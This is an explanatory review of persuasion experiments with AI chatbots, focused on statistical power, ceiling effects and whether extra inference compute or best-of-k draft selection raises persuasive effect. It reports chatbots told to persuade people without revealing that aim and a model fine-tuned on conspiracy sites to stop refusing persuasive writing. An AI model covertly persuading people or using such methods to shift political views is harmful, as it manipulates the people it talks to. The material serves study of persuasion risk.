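# Statistical Power and Ceiling Effects in Measuring Whether More Inference Compute Makes AI More Persuasive

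## How experiments measure persuasion and what a flat result means

Chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) can change people's minds about political questions. Researchers measure by how much in randomized experiments, some with tens of thousands of participants. They also want to know whether putting more resources into a chatbot makes it more persuasive. A developer can put those resources into training or into inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses to produce its replies. Experiments that compare chatbots with more and fewer resources often give flat or nearly flat results, meaning little or no gain in persuasion. A flat result could mean that persuasion has reached a limit, or that the experiment had little chance of detecting a gain. Judging which is likelier requires knowing what these experiments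 measure.

### From one participant's answers to an average effect

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three of the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 participants in the UK and 19 language models. A participant in the first experiment signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and writes a few sentences to show that she is paying attention. A program then randomly picks one political issue for her, such as the proposal that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

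She answers three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: how much she supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" answer so that a high number always means support for the policy, then average the three. If she answers 40, 55 and 38, the 55 becomes 45 and her pre-treatment attitude is 41.

Participants are then randomly assigned to groups. In that first experiment, according to the supplement by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, three quarters of participants had a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim. If a participant already agreed, the model was to strengthen that agreement. Another 5% read a single persuasive message, and the remaining 20% formed the control group, most of whom chatted with a model about something non-political. (Topics in the two later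 experiments included dogs, cats and working from home.) Persuasive conversations could last from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

Suppose our participant now averages 53, a rise of 12 points. That rise is not yet a measure of persuasion, because people give slightly different numbers when they answer the same question twice, and we don't know what she would have answered after nine minutes on the subject of dogs instead. The control group shows the average change without the persuasion. Here are eight invented participants, with her in the first row.

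| Conversation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 41 | 53 | +12 |
| Persuasive | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Persuasive | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Persuasive | 55 | 74 | +19 |
| *Average* | *46.5* | *56.5* | *+10* |
| Neutral | 45 | 46 | +1 |
| Neutral | 66 | 65 | −1 |
| Neutral | 25 | 27 | +2 |
| Neutral | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| *Average* | *46.5* | *46.5* | *0* |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages, 56.5 − 46.5 = 10 percentage points (pp), where a percentage point is one point on the 0–100 scale. An average of 10 could come from everybody moving ten points or from one person in five moving fifty, so it does not mean that 10% of people switched sides.

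Real groups never start out exactly level, as these two do. Researchers therefore fit an equation of roughly this form:

$$\text{after}_i = a + b \cdot \text{before}_i + \tau \cdot T_i + e_i$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if person $i$ had the persuasive conversation and 0 if they were in the control group, $e_i$ is what the equation doesn't explain, and $\tau$ is the persuasive effect. Including the "before" answer makes the estimate of $\tau$ more precise because it removes much of the variation that comes from people starting with different opinions.

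Studies give their control groups different tasks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), controls used the same chat interface to discuss fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), they chatted about travel. That choice mattered a good deal because half of the study's twelve topics concerned people's dealings with chatbots, so merely using one might have shifted opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an unrelated video or a blank page, so its measured effect includes any effect of simply chatting with a chatbot. The choice of control task has little effect on a comparison between two chatbots, since participants in both groups have chatted with one.

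### What counts as inference compute

Model size, training compute and inference compute are easy to confuse. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training compute is the arithmetic used to set them. The figures that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues give for open models work out to six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so training a model with half a billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The developer does this training once, whereas inference compute is the arithmetic needed each time the model produces a reply.

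Training compute and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, searched through possible continuations during play and could not have beaten top players without this search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) cites a finding from board games that increasing training compute tenfold produced the same improvement as increasing inference compute fifteenfold. This finding doesn't establish that persuasion has a similar trade-off, since a conversation about net zero, unlike a board game, has no definite winner.

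For a chatbot, extra inference compute takes four main forms.

The most familiar way to use more inference compute is longer private reasoning, where the model writes out its working before it replies and the participant sees only the reply. Experimenters can usually cap the length of this reasoning, so it seems ideal to vary.

Best-of-k selection uses extra inference compute to generate several candidate replies and select one. In the second experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a model drafted 12 replies at every turn (20 in the third experiment), a reward model scored each for how persuasive it was likely to be, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Drafting therefore took at least 12 times as much compute. The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, so any gain combines the effects of extra inference compute and extra training data.

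Planning and search methods explore partial answers, drop the weak ones and build on the rest. They are attractive because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, one wrong early step in a single line of reasoning spoils everything that follows. A persuader might sketch several arguments and guess how the participant would respond to each before choosing which to use.

Finally, a model can use tools, such as a web search for a recent statistic. Each use adds material for the model to process and often another round of drafting. *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (2026) compares such pipelines with answering in one go.

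More inference compute does not reliably improve results, even on tasks with right answers. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that no strategy for using test-time compute, another common name for inference compute, is best everywhere. It also cites work in which longer reasoning often lowered accuracy.

Changing the reasoning-effort setting may barely change how much a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that on arithmetic problems, the high and low settings produced reasoning of almost exactly the same length, and that the setting worked more like an upper limit on reasoning than a way to control its amount. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) encountered a similar problem and measured the compute used rather than relying on the amount requested. A persuasion experiment that skips this check could compare two groups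 whose chatbots reasoned the same amount.

A clean test also keeps the model fixed. A bigger model uses more computation for every word it produces, so swapping models changes size, training and inference compute together. Swapping also changes the final stages of training, which affect persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a 3.50 pp difference between two releases of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that they believed to be equal in scale.

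### The effect against control and the marginal gain

Call the cheaper setting A, the costlier one B and the control group C, and write $\bar{Y}$ for a group's average final attitude. The persuasive effects are

$$\tau_A = \bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_C, \qquad \tau_B = \bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_C,$$

and the marginal gain from the extra compute is

$$\tau_B - \tau_A = \bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A.$$

The control group's result cancels out of the comparison between the two compute settings. An experiment can therefore show clearly that both settings persuade and still provide very little evidence about which persuades more.

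In a hypothetical experiment, 500 people talk to A, 500 talk to B, and 500 have a neutral chat. A shows an effect of 10 percentage points (pp) and B an effect of 11 pp. Each group's average, after adjustment for starting attitudes, has a standard error of 0.7 pp. The standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new people. The difference between two averages includes the error of both, so its standard error is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1 pp.

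A 95% confidence interval runs roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and drew the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval is 8.1 to 11.9 pp for A and 9.1 to 12.9 pp for B. Both are far from zero, so A and B are both clearly persuasive. For the marginal gain, the interval is −0.9 to 2.9 pp. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes zero, so the gain is not significant. The gain is about a tenth of the size of either effect, but its standard error is as large as theirs.

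Statistical power is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result when a real effect of a stated size exists. If B's true advantage is 1 pp, this experiment has a power of about 17%, so it would miss that advantage about five times out of six. For the 10 pp effect against control, its power is practically 100%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. At 80% power, it is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.8 pp here. Halving it requires four times as many participants.

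In their first experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured persuasive effects, relative to control, of 8.43 percentage points (pp) for GPT-4o and 8.70 pp for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The standard errors were 0.26 and 0.31 pp. Each effect is about thirty times its standard error, but the 0.27 pp gap between the models is about the same size as either standard error.

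An experiment with human persuaders shows the same thing less precisely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same procedure to compare AI with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. Of these debaters, 43 then had eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had out-persuaded them. The coached debaters were clearly persuasive, moving people 9.7 pp relative to control. They improved on their own earlier performance by 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.8 pp and a minimum detectable effect of a little over 2 pp, so the coaching may have done nothing, or it may have added a quarter to the debaters' persuasive effect.

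### Three readings of a flat curve

Plot persuasive effect against inference compute and suppose the line comes out level. There are three things this could mean.

One possible explanation for a flat result is that no gain exists. Either the extra reasoning or drafts change nothing that participants respond to, or people have already moved as far as a conversation can move them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues mention influential theories of communication in which persuadability has hard psychological limits. But a non-significant result is weak support for this explanation. Stronger support would require an interval narrow enough to rule out any gain worth caring about, and the interval for the coaching result, for example, is far too wide.

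A flat result can also mean that a gain exists but is too small for the experiment to detect. Best-of-k selection may be an example. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues applied it to commercial models in their second experiment, with about 4,000 participants in the comparison, the estimated gain was −0.08 pp, with an interval from −1.05 to 0.88. In their third experiment, with nearly 18,000, the estimate was 0.80 pp and clearly significant. The third experiment used more candidates and a partly different set of models, so the true gain may have differed too. Still, 0.80 lies inside the second experiment's interval, and an experiment that precise would detect a true gain of 0.80 pp less than 40% of the time.

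The remaining possibility is that a gain exists but the setup reduces or hides it. This can happen through a ceiling effect, where people start so near the top of the scale that little change can be measured. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100, for example, can rise by at most five points. To avoid this, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose ten issues for their first experiment partly because public support for those issues was moderate. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's advantage was 8.7 pp among people who started fairly low on the attitude scale (the 25th percentile) but 3.7 pp among those who started fairly high (the 75th). They suggest that less room for change may explain part of the drop. A ceiling could shrink the measured gain from more inference compute in the same way, because that gain is also a difference between persuaders.

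The rules of the conversation can also suppress a gain. When the researchers in the same study held AI to the length and speed of a human debater, about 55 words per message instead of 294 and a wait of about 92 seconds, its effect fell by 4.2 pp. If a persuader that uses more compute has an advantage because it has more to say, a tight word cap will hide that advantage. Such a cap is a limit on the persuader's side, as is an effort setting that leaves the amount of reasoning unchanged.

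The three readings can also be true at once. For example, if a ceiling cuts a gain of 1.5 percentage points to 0.8, the sample may be too small to detect it.

A curve with diminishing returns should not count as flat. For training compute, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.59 pp for every tenfold increase, or 3.19 pp for a hundredfold increase. This is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, but on an ordinary axis it bends and seems to level off even though it keeps rising. Each further percentage point requires about 4.3 times as much compute as the one before, and doubling the compute adds about half a point. Inference compute may not follow the same slope. If it did, doubling the reasoning budget would add only about 0.5 pp, and the invented experiment above, with its 1,500 participants, would almost always produce a flat result.

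## What human experiments have found about larger models and extra compute

Researchers have run large experiments on whether bigger models are better at persuading people. Only one experiment has come close to testing inference compute, by having a chatbot draft many replies at every turn and send the most promising one. No human experiment seems to have tested reasoning effort, the setting that a user of a modern chatbot is most likely to change.

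### Single messages and the logarithmic curve

In an early study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 arguments of roughly 150 to 250 words each on ten US political issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these arguments, an argument by a human researcher, or nothing, and then measured how much people agreed with the relevant policy.

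A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 pp. The effect grew by 1.26 pp (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count, which is about a 2.72-fold increase in parameters. That is 0.87 pp per doubling (1.26 × ln 2) and 2.9 pp per tenfold increase (1.26 × ln 10).

If $N$ is the number of parameters, the fitted curve and its steepness are

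$$\text{effect}(N) = a + 1.26\,\ln N, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{effect}}{dN} = \frac{1.26}{N}.$$

The steepness falls in proportion to size. Adding a billion parameters to a one-billion-parameter model adds 0.87 pp, while adding a billion to a 300-billion-parameter model adds 0.004 pp. On an ordinary axis, where every billion takes up the same width, nearly all of the graph therefore shows the part where little happens:

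| Parameters | Predicted gain | Share of the total gain | Share of an ordinary axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 billion | 2.9 pp | 40% | 3% |
| 10 to 100 billion | 2.9 pp | 40% | 30% |
| 100 to 300 billion | 1.4 pp | 19% | 67% |

On a linear axis, the curve rises steeply and then appears to level off, but on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line. The 2024 paper shows both graphs side by side.

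The paper describes the leading models of the day, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. This is consistent with the direct comparisons, in which neither clearly beat a model with seven billion parameters. It is less consistent with the fitted slope, because 2.9 pp per tenfold increase is half of the average effect. Either the two leading models were less persuasive than the fitted line predicts, or the comparisons between single models were too noisy to show the difference. The researchers tested whether the line curves by adding squared and cubed terms, and found no evidence that it does.

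They predicted an "imminent ceiling" of around 12 percentage points for static messages, mainly because the advantage of larger models seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, which the best models already did every time. The prediction was about single messages from models not trained to persuade.

### Larger models in conversation

In experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, a conversation with a model moved people further than a 200-word message from the same model. The difference was 2.94 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5.

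Those three experiments ran in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025 and drew 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 responses. The 76,977 responses came from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The first experiment used ten political issues, and the other two used 697 others. For each persuasive conversation, a program randomly picked the model and, in nearly all cases, one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting many facts. In about half of the conversations, it also gave the model information about the participant. The 19 models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to Grok-3, whose training took an estimated 64,000 times as much compute.

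To study scale, the researchers used 17 models without any special training for persuasion. Ten were open models that the researchers trained to chat using the same 100,000 example conversations, so these models differ mainly in size and in the amount of text used in their earlier training. The ten models' results in the first experiment were as follows.

| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
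|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 26 | 1.7 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 58 | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 168 | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 336 | 4.9 |
| Llama 8B | 720 | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 768 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1,296 | 6.3 |
| Llama 70B | 6,300 | 8.0 |
| Llama 405B | 36,450 | 8.7 |

Most of these effects have a standard error of 0.5 or 0.6 pp, so the small reversals mean little, but the overall trend is clear. Among the uniformly tuned models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.83 pp (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all 17 models the gain was 1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13), and it barely changed when Hackenburg and colleagues weighted the sample to match the UK census.

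These slopes aren't directly comparable to the 2024 figure of 2.9 pp, which is per tenfold increase in parameters. Developers often train larger models on more text. If text grew in proportion to parameters, ten times the parameters would mean a hundred times the training compute, and the 2.9 pp would equal 1.45 pp per tenfold increase in compute.

The trend for the uniformly tuned models may flatten as training compute grows, even on a logarithmic axis. A simple line through the five models with the least training compute rises by about 2.7 pp per tenfold increase, while a line through the other five rises by about 1.5 pp. When the researchers compared a straight line with a flexible curve, the curve predicted left-out models slightly better, but by less than twice the standard error of the difference, so they kept the straight line. That choice seems reasonable for describing these models,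 but the line is a weaker basis for predicting results beyond their range.

Comparing larger and smaller models doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute. Llama 3.1 405B does roughly fifty times as much arithmetic per word as Llama 3.1 8B, but it also took fifty times as much compute to train, so these experiments can't show how much of the gain in persuasiveness comes from each.

### Why the slope almost vanishes among commercial models

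The developers of the other seven models, including OpenAI and xAI, did the final training themselves. Among these models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of only 0.32 pp (interval −1.18 to 1.85). Someone who saw only this result might conclude that scale no longer matters for the largest models.

The trouble is post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, when a developer shapes how it talks and follows instructions. Each company does this differently and keeps most of the details private. A rough equation shows why that matters:

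$$\text{effect}_i = a + b\,\log_{10} C_i + P_i + e_i$$

$C_i$ is model $i$'s training compute, $b$ is the gain in persuasiveness per tenfold increase in compute, $P_i$ is the persuasiveness added by post-training, and $e_i$ is random error. For the ten uniformly tuned models, $P_i$ is about the same, so it cancels out when they are compared. For the commercial models, $P_i$ varies and nobody outside the companies can measure it. If the models with the most compute have less persuasive post-training, the estimate of $b$ will be too low.

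In the third experiment, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 pp and Grok-3 had an effect of 9.05 pp, although Grok-3's training took an estimated twelve times as much compute. If each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 pp, Grok-3 should have been about 2 pp ahead. It was 2.7 pp behind, so differences other than compute would have to account for about 4.7 pp. With only seven models, one such pair can flatten the fitted line between compute and persuasion.

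Qwen1.5-72B is a cleaner illustration because the experiment included two versions of it, with the same size and training text. The version that the researchers tuned had an effect of 6.26 pp, and the version that its developer tuned had an effect of 8.68 pp. The 2.4 pp gap is about what the 1.83 pp slope predicts for a twentyfold increase in training compute.

The 0.32 pp estimate is poor evidence of a plateau because its interval includes both zero and, just barely, the 1.83 pp found under uniform tuning. A direct test found that the two slopes differ by 1.39 pp (0.11 to 2.72), but it can't distinguish a weaker effect of scale from uneven post-training.

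The experiments do support the claim that post-training can matter more than scale. The two GPT-4o releases that differed by 3.50 pp came out seven months apart. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the experiments with university partners, notes in *How do AI models persuade?* that this difference exceeds the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in training compute.

In a smaller experiment, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 2026) kept model size fixed and deliberately varied the tuning. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, partly so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text. They trained that model further on persuasive arguments to make a second version, then trained the second on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, a method called preference optimisation,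 to make a third. The 835 American participants read texts on ten issues, either from one of these versions, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

Training on persuasive arguments beat the conspiracy training alone by 0.30 standard deviations of attitude change. Preference optimisation added only 0.03. But GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text either, although GPT-4 Turbo's messages had clearly moved readers in the 2024 study. Dalmiere and colleagues had about 167 people per group and planned their sample around a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a modest gain from preference optimisation.

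### Twelve drafts for every reply

The closest that human experiments have come to testing inference compute is the best-of-k part of the *Science* paper, in which a reward model picked each reply from 12 drafts, or from 20 in the third experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues built that reward model from GPT-4o. They cut earlier conversations off at each turn and trained the model to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. They also had it predict the person's next message, whether the person had given the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. These side tasks were meant to keep it from memorising quirks of the training data.

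In the second experiment, choosing among drafts added 2.32 percentage points (pp) (p < .001) to the two open models' baseline effect of 7.3 pp. For the commercial models, the change was −0.08 pp (p = .864) in the second experiment and +0.80 pp (p < .001) in the third. Averaging these, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a gain of 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05) on a baseline of 9.8 pp. The relative gain was about 6% for the commercial models and about 32% for the open ones.

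| Model | Drafts per turn | Effect with one draft (pp) | Effect with the top-scored draft (pp) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Second experiment* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| *Third experiment* | | | | |
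| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

In the table's third experiment, the two models that were already the most persuasive gained the most. If persuasion had a ceiling at around 10 pp, they should have gained the least. The gains for single models are noisy, so this is only suggestive evidence against a ceiling.

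Dropout could have biased the results, because in the second experiment 4.1% of people left after encountering a commercial model with the reward model, compared with 2.8% without it. When the researchers replaced each missing final answer with the person's starting attitude, the three gains became 2.22, −0.17 and 0.74 pp, so dropout does not explain the pattern.

Why might the open models have gained so much more? A simple model of the selection helps. Suppose that the drafts for a turn vary in how persuasive they would really be, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation $r$ with that real persuasiveness. If both follow a bell curve, the chosen draft is on average better than a random draft by

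$$\text{gain per reply} = r \cdot \sigma \cdot m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is how far the highest of $k$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

Only $m_k$ depends directly on the number of drafts, and it grows slowly. Going from 12 drafts to 20, an increase of two thirds, raises the predicted gain by 15%. The other two terms depend on the models. If a chatbot writes nearly the same reply every time, $\sigma$ is small and picking the best draft helps little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this happened with the commercial models, whose post-training may make their replies more consistent. If the reward model's scores are unrelated to the drafts' quality, $r$ is zero and extra drafts don't help.

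Because $r$ depends on the reward model's training data, the result doesn't isolate inference compute. A cleaner test, which neither experiment ran, would keep the same reward model and vary only the number of drafts, say 2 against 20. Two commercial models appeared in both experiments and gained more with 20 drafts than with 12. But the second experiment's estimates for single models are uncertain by about 1.7 pp either way, which is too much to draw a conclusion from the difference.

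Even so, the open-model result is hard to dismiss. In the second experiment, moving from the 8B to the 405B Llama model added 1.7 pp. Keeping the 8B model and choosing among 12 drafts added 3.0 pp, which put it slightly above GPT-4o. The 8B model wrote the drafts, but a version of GPT-4o read and scored all 12 before each reply. That scoring also used inference compute, so AISI's description of a small open model matching much larger ones is true of the model that wrote the replies but not of the whole system.

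Selection may also be able to produce larger gains than these. All the drafts for a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, so the reward model could not select, for example, a story over a list of statistics. The researchers expect selecting across strategies to work better, because the drafts would differ more.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, including the coached debaters mentioned earlier. They ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans beforehand), with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The first three measured attitudes much as the *Science* experiments did, but the persuader could be an AI or a human.

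The human persuaders were strong. They included 132 ordinary survey workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers offered £1,000 to the best persuader in each of the selected groups. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations each.

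AI beat the survey workers by 8.2 pp, the tournament winners by 5.6 pp, the debaters by 4.6 pp and the canvassers by 5.9 pp. Its effect relative to control, pooled over the first two experiments, was 13.9 pp, and none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person relative to control, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers.

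When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

This makes it harder to interpret the flat results among commercial models as evidence of a general limit on persuasion. People moved further in these conversations than the 12 pp that the 2024 study proposed as a ceiling for single messages. The two numbers come from different countries, issues and formats, so the gap between them does not measure progress. But a text conversation can evidently have an effect larger than about 10 pp.

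The experiments did not compare AI with more and less inference compute. They used several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these differ in much more than compute. The debaters took about a minute and a half to reply, while the AI replied with a delay of less than a second. That left the AI little time for private reasoning, which suggests that it won these contests without much of it. It is unknown whether more reasoning would have widened the gap.

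### Reasoning effort

A direct test would randomly assign people to the same chatbot with either a small or a large reasoning budget, keep everything else equal, and compare their final attitudes. No such experiment seems to have appeared in the research literature. One could exist in a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model, or in AISI's more recent testing.

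Several related studies do not isolate the effect of model size or extra compute on people. *Talk2AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large for weekly conversations on the same topic over four weeks. Any difference between the chatbots could come from size, training or style. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) switched a model's reasoning on and off, but the listeners were other language models.

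More reasoning could make a model more or less persuasive. *PerSo* (2026) tests how well models understand persuasive conversations, including what the people in them feel, believe and intend. With reasoning switched on, the largest version of Qwen 3.5 tested identified emotions correctly 48.75% of the time, up from 41%. All three versions got slightly worse at identifying intentions, and the middle-sized one fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. A persuader that reasons for longer might therefore be better at judging a person's emotions but worse at judging their intentions. Nobody in the test was being persuaded, so it can't show how either change would affect attitudes.

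If participants in a persuasion experiment could read the model's reasoning, a larger compute budget would also give them more to read, and any gain in persuasion could come from that extra text. *Watching AI Think* (2026) showed users short "thinking" statements about a chatbot's values or its plan for replying, and found that the content of these statements affected how capable and well-meaning the chatbot seemed.

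## Number of participants needed to tell two persuaders apart

Choosing among many drafts raised the persuasive effect of commercial models by less than 1 percentage point on average. Detecting a gain that small takes thousands of people in each group. A formula gives the number needed, and it can also be used to calculate the smallest gain that could have been detected by the studies published so far that found no clear gain.

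### The sample-size formula

Suppose that $n$ people talk to a chatbot on a cheaper setting and another $n$ talk to the same chatbot on a costlier one. The standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures how widely final attitudes spread around each group's average, and its square is the variance. Each average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between the two averages includes the error of both:

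$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

At the usual 5% level, researchers call a difference significant when their estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is $\delta$, estimates from repeated experiments form a bell curve centred on $\delta$, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. An experiment has 80% power when that point falls exactly on the significance threshold:

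$$\delta - 0.84\,\text{SE} = 1.96\,\text{SE}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = 2.80\,\text{SE}$$

Substituting the standard error and solving for $n$ gives the number of people in each group:

$$n = 2 \times 2.80^2 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For 90% power, the 15.7 becomes 21.0.

The table below uses an illustrative standard deviation of 25 points. Its last column shows the cost of participants' conversation time alone, at £2.80 per person. That rate is based on the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, in which Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour and the median conversation in the first experiment took 14 minutes.

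| True difference | People per group | Conversation pay, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | 98 | £550 |
| 3 pp | 1,090 | £6,100 |
| 1 pp | 9,800 | £55,000 |
| 0.5 pp | 39,000 | £220,000 |

The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. With 98 people per group, an experiment can usually detect a chatbot's 10 pp persuasive effect. The same experiment has only about 6% power to detect a 1 pp difference between two chatbots, and it would give a significant result 5% of the time even if they were identical.

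Adding people to only one group has a limited benefit. In the first two experiments of the 2026 contest, AI held 6,489 conversations and each class of human persuader held about 1,000. Compared with having 1,000 conversations in each group, increasing one group to 6,489 cuts the standard error by 24%, while an unlimited number would cut it by 29%.

### The standard deviation in real experiments

Published results contain enough information to replace the illustrative 25 with a real figure. For the gain from coaching, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5 pp. Such an interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.77 pp. The debaters held 1,030 conversations before coaching and 1,081 after it, which gives

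$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.765}{\sqrt{1/1030 + 1/1081}} \approx 17.6 \text{ pp}.$$

This figure is approximate. The published interval is rounded, so the figure could be anywhere from about 17.0 to 18.2, and the researchers' model also accounted for repeat participants.

The best-of-k comparisons in the *Science* experiments point to a slightly smaller standard deviation of about 16 pp, if the groups were roughly equal in size. In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that personalisation, meaning giving the system information about the participant, added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64). The standard error of that estimate is 0.107 pp, which would take about 45,000 conversations per group if the standard deviation were 16 pp. The three experiments contained just over 91,000 persuasive conversations, which is consistent with two groups of that size.

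All of these standard deviations describe the variation left after adjusting for starting attitudes, so they are smaller than the raw spread of opinion. Using a standard deviation of 16 instead of 25 cuts every sample size in the table by 59%. Detecting a 1 pp difference then takes about 4,000 people per group, and detecting a 0.5 pp difference takes about 16,000.

### Why the two best-of-k results are compatible

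For commercial models, the estimated effect of best-of-k selection was near zero in the second *Science* experiment (−0.08 pp) and clearly positive in the third (0.80 pp). These results do not necessarily mean that the method failed in one experiment and worked in the other.

We can use the p-values to calculate each result's standard error. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true gain were zero. A p-value of .864 puts the estimate 0.17 standard errors from zero, so the second experiment's standard error was about 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47 pp. The published interval gives 0.49 pp, and rounding explains the difference. A p-value below .001 puts the estimate at least 3.29 standard errors from zero, so the third experiment's standard error was at most 0.80 / 3.29 = 0.24 pp.

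The second experiment's minimum detectable effect was therefore about 1.4 pp. If the true gain was 0.80 pp, the experiment had a 37% to 40% chance of detecting it, depending on which standard error one uses. It would have needed about 6,300 people per group for 80% power, roughly three times as many as it had. Detecting the 2.32 pp gain that the open models showed would require only about 750 people per group at the same power.

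Suppose the true gain in both experiments was 0.63 percentage points, the figure Hackenburg and colleagues got by combining them. The second experiment would then give a non-significant result 75% of the time, and the third would give a significant one 75% of the time. Both would happen about 57% of the time, so this apparently contradictory pair of results is more likely than all the other combinations together.

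Comparing the two results directly leads to the same conclusion. They differ by 0.88 pp, with a standard error of about 0.55 pp and a 95% interval from −0.19 to 1.95. The true gains may differ, but these results don't show that 20 drafts work and 12 don't.

Results for single models are weaker still. In the second experiment, each model had only about 15% power to detect a gain of 0.80 pp, so a reader who looked at GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 alone would very likely have found no statistically significant effect, whether or not there was one.

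### The coached debaters

Coaching is a useful comparison because, like a compute upgrade, it gives the same persuaders more resources. The experiment's minimum detectable effect was about 2.1 percentage points, so it had only a 26% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 percentage point.

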